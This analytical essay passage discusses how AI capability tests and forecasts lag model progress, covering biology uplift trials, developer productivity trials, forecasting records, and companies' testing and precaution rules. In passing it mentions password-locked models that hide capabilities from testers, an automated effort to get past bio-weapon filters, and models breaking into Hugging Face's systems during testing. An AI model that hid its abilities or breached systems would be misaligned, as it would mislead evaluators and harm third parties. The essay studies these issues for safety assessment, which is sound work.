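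Novices gained far more when the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, since 17% is about 3.4 times 5%. The novices showed no gain on one test that required long answers about virology, scoring 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

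### Is hands-on skill the real obstacle?

One explanation for the gap between on-screen and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A novice can read how to keep a sample sterile and still contaminate it. If most novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, a model that gives better written advice will not help them much, and weak laboratory results could persist through several generations of models.

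Some results from the Active Site trial support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show a technique. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

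Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that people can put most of what such a project requires into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. RAND published their paper less than two years after its own reassuring study.

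Neither piece of evidence is conclusive. The bomb-maker's case shows that an untrained person can succeed, but it is a famous case, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. Conversations with a model can show that its advice is accurate, but not that a novice could follow it. Most of the Active Site participants failed, even though they had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned.

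The tacit-skill explanation fits the overall result better than it fits the details of the novices' failures. Hong and colleagues expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which depends heavily on clean technique and a trained eye. But more than half succeeded without AI, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Novices had much more trouble assembling DNA, for which the models had to analyse genetic sequences and recommend materials. The models often got these wrong. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to order the right ones. A model that makes fewer such mistakes could remove that obstacle without improving anyone's manual skills.

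The five people who finished the core tasks with only the internet are also evidence that a lack of hands-on skill doesn't stop every novice who has a good laboratory. A real attacker would have to find the laboratory and materials and join all the steps together, none of which the trial required. OpenAI observed in 2024 that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely than a lack of information to hold attackers back, and that this could change if more companies offer laboratories that customers operate remotely. I would therefore treat a lack of hands-on skill as a real obstacle for now, but still run the next trial.

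The trial also included only novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained biologists may benefit more because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. A trial with undergraduates can't show whether a model meets a threshold such as Anthropic's CB-2, which concerns the work of rare experts.

### Slower than the models

Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. A co-author, writing for METR (2026), explains that such a trial takes many weeks, while a company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session and in the same month that Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Participants had spent most of their time with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3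 and other models of that generation.

Only the AI group's result has aged in this way, because it describes models that people have largely stopped using. The internet group's success rate describes what novices can do without AI, which changes slowly, so researchers can compare later results with it. The co-author regards this baseline as one of the trial's main contributions, because experts had disagreed about it. The trial also led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, which was reasonable for the models of mid-2025. It would be much less reasonable to apply the same reduction to the models of December 2026 without further evidence.

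Better tools and more practice could also change the result for the same models. The co-author notes that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine, and that outside developers may need months to build useful tools around a model. Tests without people have similar elicitation gaps, but in trials with people the improvement may come from the user.

### Developers who were slower with AI

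The clearest case of a trial result that needed revision comes from software work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial for which METR recruited 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. They had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed that it had made them 20% faster.

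Becker and colleagues wrote that their finding did not rule out gains in the same setting from future models or from better prompting and scaffolding of existing ones. METR started a second trial that August, after many programmers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Start of trial | Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
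| August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the later estimates rules out zero effect, but the returning programmers' change from 19% longer to 18% shorter is larger than chance would usually produce if the errors in the two trials were independent. However, only ten of the original 16 came back, and those ten may have worked better with AI than the others from the start.

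METR (2026) considers the second trial unreliable for another reason. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that would have gained most, and METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit. A trial can thus show a small effect partly because the technology has become too useful for people to give up.

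Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but METR's first trial, under way that month, found that AI slowed programmers down. The survey estimate was of value rather than speed and came from different people, but the programmers in the trial wrongly thought AI had sped them up.

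METR has since tried giving everyone AI and varying the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This design directly measures how much a newer model adds, and nobody has to work without AI. But it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, which an assessor needs to know to judge the risk from a novice with no other source of help.

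Speeding up one part of a job may add little to the final result. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that AI coding tools raised programmers' productivity, but that the firms' output rose by less. With AI agents, code review held up the work because it took longer and led to more revisions. A trial's finding that AI adds little to a whole job can therefore still hold after several better models, if the job is held up by a step that AI doesn't speed up. Hands-on laboratory work may be such a step, but code review need not be one for criminals, who can skip it when they write malicious software.

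### Old models in new papers

The Becker and Hong studies both used leading models and put the date in their titles. Most published research is less careful. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers, most of them published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used Epoch AI's index of general capability to compare the models in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

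The median paper was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the index. Some researchers had tested old models, and others had used a smaller, cheaper version when a stronger one from the same company was available.

The size of the gap is less certain than one might expect from the number of papers. Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate it for only 12,668 of them, and they had to estimate when most of the tests took place, because only 18% of the papers they could read in full gave a date. If an estimated date is too late, the gap looks too large, because better models will have come out between the test and that date. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main figure. Those papers may not be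 typical, because researchers who record the date may also take more care in choosing a model.

About half of the abstracts (52.5%) drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models the researchers had tested. Among full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21% reported whether that feature was on. Someone who reads that AI can't do a task may therefore be reading about a small model from two years earlier, with extended reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist to fix this.

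These papers cover ordinary professional work, and few bear on weapons or hacking. But an official looking for evidence on a dangerous capability depends on the same slow publication process, and a summary can easily leave out which models were tested. For example, "Mid-2025 models did not significantly help novices complete three laboratory tasks" can become "AI doesn't help novices make viruses".

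A finding about an old model can still be true of a new one. Gringras and Salahshoor, who did not rerun any of the tests with better models, caution that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A newer model might fail the same task for the same reason, as Mythos 5.1 did when it showed the same lack of new ideas as Mythos 5. An old study is worth repeating with a current model because only that can show whether the answer has changed.

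## What forecasters and officials concluded from weak performance

Officials can rarely wait for someone to repeat an old study with a current model, so they have to judge from the poor results they have. Forecasters do too, but they write down numbers that other people can check later.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, up to October 2026, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly, because what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

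| Subject of the forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
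| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd was more bullish than most of the people he reviewed, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. But when he joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, he didn't expect models to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. Models came within three points of that score more than three years earlier than he expected them to reach it.

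Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also assumed scores would rise by a fixed amount each period, when he should have assumed they would multiply. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, and three more doublings take it to 32%, whereas three more rises of two points take it to 10%. Doubling has to slow down as a score approaches 100%, but a model that still fails nearly every task is far from that limit. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes in late 2025.

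Most of the misses in the table probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses. If progress had slowed to the older trend, forecasters who guessed halfway between that trend and the newer one would have predicted too much progress on nearly every measure. The record shows that one trend continued for 18 months, which isn't enough to conclude that forecasters always expect too little progress.

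The error about mathematics was partly of a different kind. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that importance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Former Google chief Eric Schmidt was one of the few who expected otherwise. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

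Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that superforecasters expected AI to beat their own benchmark score at forecasting by 2028, sooner than experts (2030) or the public (2033) did. Even 2028 appears to have been too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts AI and superforecasters about level in the summer of 2026.

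### A warning sign that came five years early

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

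In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected that to happen only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. The median forecast was therefore at least five years too late for an event that respondents linked to a fivefold rise in risk. Anyone who had relied on it would have had no reason yet to prepare.

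The experts also thought that precautions could remove most of the added risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Because these measures take time to introduce, misjudging when AI will reach this capability could do more damage than misjudging the size of the risk.

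The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey of 77 people, whose median estimate was again 0.3%. It began no earlier than August 2025, months after o3 met the condition. The respondents were different, and the definition was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. But if people had treated the virology test as the warning the first group described, their estimates should have been higher.

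Many respondents may not have known that a model had passed, or they may have known and decided that answering questions about experiments matters less than they once thought. That change of mind can be sensible, because someone who expects an ability in the 2030s may imagine it arriving together with many others. It can also be a way to move the threshold each time a model crosses it. The two surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

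### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. On 12 August, Axios' *AI+* (2025) wrote that it had "landed with a thud despite strong benchmark scores". Much of the anger was about the product. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* lists a broken router (the software that chooses which model answers), tight usage limits and an unpopular change of personality. These problems are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do with the model.

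The model was good but not startling. *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the model topped two public leaderboards, usually by only a few points, and improved modestly on o3.

Commentators drew much larger conclusions. On 12 August 2025, *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport in The New Yorker, presented GPT-5 as the latest sign that progress on language models "has stalled". In his summary of the argument, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport argues that companies had made large gains by training ever larger models on more text. He says this approach was yielding less, and the post-training they had turned to could only improve models on narrower tasks.

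Like Vannevar Bush on missiles, Newport reasoned from a real obstacle, but progress didn't depend only on overcoming it. In March 2025, Todd had listed four sources of improvement: initial training, reinforcement learning, more computation while a model answers, and better scaffolding. By his account, all four were still producing gains in October 2026.

David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, posted on 9 August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong." He argued that if AI were about to improve itself explosively, one model would have left the others behind, but the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other. He added that the AI race "is highly dynamic so this could change." Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints the whole post, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) gives its date and his role.

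His colleague Sriram Krishnan was more definite, writing that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do any intellectual work a capable person can. Mowshowitz, writing on 9 September, agreed if "imminent" meant within six months or a year, but not if it meant within several years.

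Sacks had a point about the race between companies. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very fast progress, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The project later estimated the real lead at zero to two months. But similar scores show only that companies are keeping up with one another, which they could do even if all of them were progressing fast.

Transformer pointed out at the time that GPT-5 fell exactly where METR's existing time-horizon curve predicted. The model seemed disappointing partly because people compared it with o3, which was only about four months old. If ability doubles every six months, a user who switches from a four-month-old model sees a gain of about 60%, while one who switches from a two-year-old model sees a sixteenfold gain. OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so most users had already received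 much of the improvement. OpenAI also had a stronger, unreleased reasoning model that had won gold-medal scores in international mathematics and programming contests.

Transformer warned that the most serious consequence might be "people like Sacks having a false sense of security". Evidence from the next few months did not support the idea of a stall. On 4 January 2026 the developer Simon Willison wrote that two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, felt like "an inflection point" for difficult programming. In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model behind the jump in browser exploits. Sacks told podcast listeners to "take this seriously" (Fortune, 2026).

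Government action came more slowly. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported on 22 May that the Treasury Secretary was privately alarmed at the slow progress on AI policy. The White House had again postponed an executive order on the subject the day before. In September Sacks, by then on a presidential advisory council, told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported on 16 September that he also suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new calls for regulation, was "orchestrated".

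The disappointment of 2025 is too simple an explanation for the delays of 2026. The administration had published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, before GPT-5 came out, and Cai and colleagues describe a dispute over jurisdiction between the Treasury and the White House's cyber director. Sacks also held much the same view of alarm about AI before and after he made an exception for hacking, so one product launch probably did not create that view. The narrower, documented error is that officials and commentators treated one release as the trend when they could have checked the trend itself.

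### Warnings that came too early

A different list of forecasts gives the opposite impression from Todd's. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By 15 August 2026 it had settled five of twelve. Only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures were all too early:

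- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected it to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Elon Musk expected it to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The ledger and Todd's review differ mostly in what they count. A claim that something will happen by a certain date can fail only by being too early, so a collection of bold claims is bound to make forecasters look as if they expect things too soon, while a panel's median can err in either direction. The people who make the boldest predictions are also unlikely to be typical forecasters.

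Some of the early claims were also vague. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls that Altman suggested in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", but by that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, a campaigner for AI regulation, told Goldman that the change of language was a way to avoid regulation, but the original forecast was wrong whatever the motive.

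*AI 2027* was early by a smaller and more measurable amount. The quantities it forecast moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70% to 90% for the scenario overall. At those speeds, a year of predicted progress takes between 13 and 18 months. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

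Forecasters also expected too much from AI in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked for predictions before the results of Active Site's trial with novices were released. The median forecaster predicted that 27% of the people with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5% did. Virologists did worst, with a median of 40%, while superforecasters predicted 16%. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but all three groups expected AI to help a great deal.

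Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That small change was probably about right, given the trial's limited statistical power. Their new forecasts for the laboratory are more debatable. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and only 11% in 2030, a rise of roughly one percentage point a year. Forecasts of such slow, steady progress have often been wrong for written tests, but this one could still prove correct if hands-on skill is the main obstacle.

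False alarms make later warnings less credible. When Sacks urged listeners to take Mythos Preview seriously, he said that anyone hearing a warning from Anthropic had to ask, "Is this part of their Chicken Little routine?" Mowshowitz, who worries far more about AI than Sacks does, also decided to give Anthropic's projections less weight after Amodei's forecast about code. Six months after that forecast, Mowshowitz estimated that AI was writing about 40% of code.

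### Slow adoption and low ability

Mowshowitz attributes Amodei's mistake mainly to overestimating how fast people would adopt the technology, rather than what it could do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based a general view of AI on this distinction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate advances in what models can do from the products companies build on them, and both from the slow changes in how people and organisations work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, even if test scores rise quickly, and they doubt that the tests measure usefulness well.

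Good evidence supports much of this. Todd reports that AI had caused no large change in economic output or employment by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had predicted. In an interview on 23 August 2026, reported by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman said that after GPT-4 he had expected AI to transform the software industry quickly, and that he now thought he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. He still handled his email by copying and pasting, although he had OpenAI's own agent to do it. METR also found in August 2025 that agents often wrote code that worked but needed further changes before anyone could use it, which suggests that automatic scoring can overstate a model's ability.

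However, in Todd's figures, both AI revenue and the share of work done with AI also rose faster than most forecasters expected, though the share was still under 6%.

Companies can fail to benefit from a better model because of their data, rules or habits, so it is a mistake to conclude from AI's small effect on most offices that it can't do much. Newport came close to this mistake in his article when he cited Marcus's remark that companies were not finding the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024. The remark may have been true even if the newer models were more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the mistake because their argument depends on distinguishing what AI can do from how widely it is used.

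Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs. An economy changes only when millions of people adopt a technology, but a serious intrusion may need only one capable group, which can adopt new tools without a long procurement process or customers to reassure. Defenders are often large organisations, so slow adoption can leave a hospital exposed to attackers who already use the new tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the most useful protection lies outside the model, in the systems that attackers target, and that defenders can use AI to find flaws first, though how well that works depends on how fast they move. Their view is more reassuring about harms that need laboratories, materials and many people working together, as most biological attacks do.

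### Why catastrophic forecasts go unscored

Todd could score forecasts about tests, work and revenue because the outcomes were known within months. Forecasts of catastrophe can rarely be scored this way. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of a decade without one would be 97% under the first estimate and 86% under the second, so a quiet decade would be only weak evidence for the first. It would take about 250 quiet years to favour the first estimate by 20 to 1, and the risk would not stay constant for that long.

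A good record on other questions is only a partial substitute. Parry and colleagues selected the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters, but the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to more than 0.7%. Forecasters who agreed about how well novices would do in a laboratory could still differ seventyfold about the risk of an outbreak. That risk also depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic and how well governments would contain it.

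## Test designs and decision rules that allow for improvement

Companies have to choose how to test a model that people will keep improving, and what to do if it does badly, without waiting 250 years to learn which forecaster was right about catastrophe. Better test designs mostly help evaluators avoid underrating the model they have. Decision rules have to cover later improvements, because no test can measure tools or successor models that don't exist yet.

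### Spending curves and partial credit

A single score depends on a token limit that someone chose, often for convenience. Evaluators can correct for this by reporting success rates at several limits, which they can calculate from one run with a high limit. In its 2024 study of GPT-4 agents, METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, which was meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. It didn't tell the agents about the limit, so it could work out afterwards how they would have scored with fewer tokens. Success rates had levelled off by 500,000 tokens, so a shortage of tokens probably didn't explain the failures. One drawback of this method is that an agent told its limit might ration its tokens better.

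AISI now publishes curves like this for hacking tests, where a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Many other evaluators don't state their token limit.

The number of attempts matters in the same way. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts per task. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten tries, because it expected that someone could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher. That rule allows for improvement, but it can miss rarer successes. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing, while one that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance. The rule would usually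 have missed an ability as unreliable as Opus 4.6's at writing Firefox exploits.

A model can improve at a long task while still scoring zero each time, and partial credit can show that improvement. It requires defining the steps and writing a reliable check for each one, as Lee and Brumley did for the 16 achievements in ExploitBench. AISI and Anthropic also give partial credit in some of their hacking tests. Partial scores are useful as a warning only if they come out in time, and Opus 4.6's partial scores on the Firefox test did not.

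### Testers who outmatch attackers

A model's failure on a test limits what attackers could do with it only if the testers are better than the attackers at using the model. Company testers have not always been the best available. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic recorded scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7, but METR had already achieved 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic stated that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that this was because Anthropic had elicited weaker performance from the model.

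Anthropic has since given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

In February 2026 Anthropic also set itself a goal of finding ways past the filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal in October with an automated system. The exercise tested safeguards rather than the model's abilities, and Anthropic judged its own results. But it compared Anthropic's efforts with those of outsiders on the same target, and evaluators need this kind of comparison to estimate the most that attackers could do.

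Outside testers need information that companies would rather keep secret, and they may have to give up some independence to get it. For example, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), although it didn't and redacted nothing.

An option that takes less work is to question the developer. For its tests of GPT-5, METR had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist". METR reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. The method works only if the company answers fully and honestly.

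### Training a model for the dangerous task

Even skilled testers may not uncover all of a model's capabilities by prompting it, as the experiments with password-locked models showed. They can instead train the model for the dangerous task and test the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. It used reinforcement learning to make the model as good as possible at capture-the-flag hacking exercises and, with access to a web browser, at tasks related to creating biological threats.

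The specially trained versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss was at most slightly ahead of other downloadable models. According to OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was rated correctly, which Stein-Perlman had already questioned. On three of the four biology tests that OpenAI reported, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model fell short of High. If o3 was dangerous, a somewhat weaker model could be too. The comparison with other downloadable models is a stronger argument, because attackers could already use those.

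Training of this kind takes computing power, specialists and dangerous practice material, and it leaves the company with a more dangerous model to guard. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee found that, as of 2025, only OpenAI had committed to doing it, and that the company's public reports gave little sign that it had followed through. The gpt-oss study is evidence that OpenAI did so for one model.

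A reader of that post objected that a model's most capable version doesn't exist yet at release, because people keep building better scaffolding. The writer agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions internally and don't seem to test those either.

### Stating the conditions of a test

The easiest improvement is to write down how the test was run, as Gringras and Salahshoor recommend in their checklist for researchers. For a dangerous capability, a useful report would list the model, the date, the tools, the token limit, the number of attempts, and whether extended reasoning and the safeguards were on. Readers could then tell when a change in any of these has made the result out of date. Stein-Perlman would also include what result would have changed the company's mind, so that readers can check the decision as well as the test.

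### Safety margins and retesting

A company can allow for improvement by acting before a model's score reaches the dangerous level. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods.

The margin has to be larger than the growth a company allows between tests. Suppose the company raises the alarm when a model is within a factor of six of the danger line, and retests after every fourfold increase. A model just outside that range can grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 short of danger.

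Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024. In a review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not confidently predict how large a margin should be. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions later. A margin is meant to allow for jumps like the one on the Firefox test in 2026.

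The review also led Anthropic to change how often it tested. The company had finished one round three days after its three-month deadline, and some tests had not used basic techniques such as having the model reason in writing. Anthropic concluded that short deadlines led to rushed work, so it decided to run a full assessment after either six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold increase in effective compute.

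Six months is a long time at recent rates of progress, since a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows 2.4-fold in that period. Triggers based on computation can also fail, because better reasoning lets a company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI gave this as a reason for automated tests that it can run frequently. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI combines these with rarer, more rigorous "Deep Dives". The rigorous tests are still needed because an automated test with poor scaffolding will produce the same error every time.

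Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as current on 2 December 2026, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also requires an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For certain risks from models in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones. A poor test that misses a new ability therefore also delays this deadline.

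### Acting when nobody can rule out danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring them, though it had not confirmed this. OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

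A company that adds protections only after a test proves a model dangerous may release a dangerous model unprotected if the test is poor. Under a precautionary rule, the company keeps protections in place until it can rule danger out. A poor test then leads to protections that may be unnecessary, which gives the company a reason to improve the test.

OpenAI applied the rule at a higher level in August 2026. After several days of tests on Astra, then unreleased, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused some internal development, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). Astra did reach the Critical level in September.

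The precaution came too late to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models had broken into its systems in July while they were still being tested. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. A company that follows such a rule may have its weakest protection while it is still learning what a model can do. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by mid-August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

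Anthropic went further and acted on a forecast. One of its thresholds is met if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of AI research. The policy applies whether Anthropic observes the doubling or only expects it. On 10 November 2026, the company disclosed in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself.

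Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that forecasts matter because, by the time a benchmark reveals faster progress, the research behind it has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A forecast avoids that delay, but outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it was still working out what should happen if the threshold was met.

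The dispute over the same threshold a few months earlier shows why a margin is useful. From figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR calculated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Measurements of research speed are probably too imprecise to reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2.

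### A worked example

Suppose a company treats a hacking time horizon of 16 hours as dangerous (a threshold chosen only for illustration). If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, a model that scores 2 hours is three doublings away, so the company appears to have about 14 months. But if the same model reaches 14 hours with a larger token budget, as AISI's estimates for the strongest models suggest it might, less than a fifth of a doubling remains, and the company has about 27 days.

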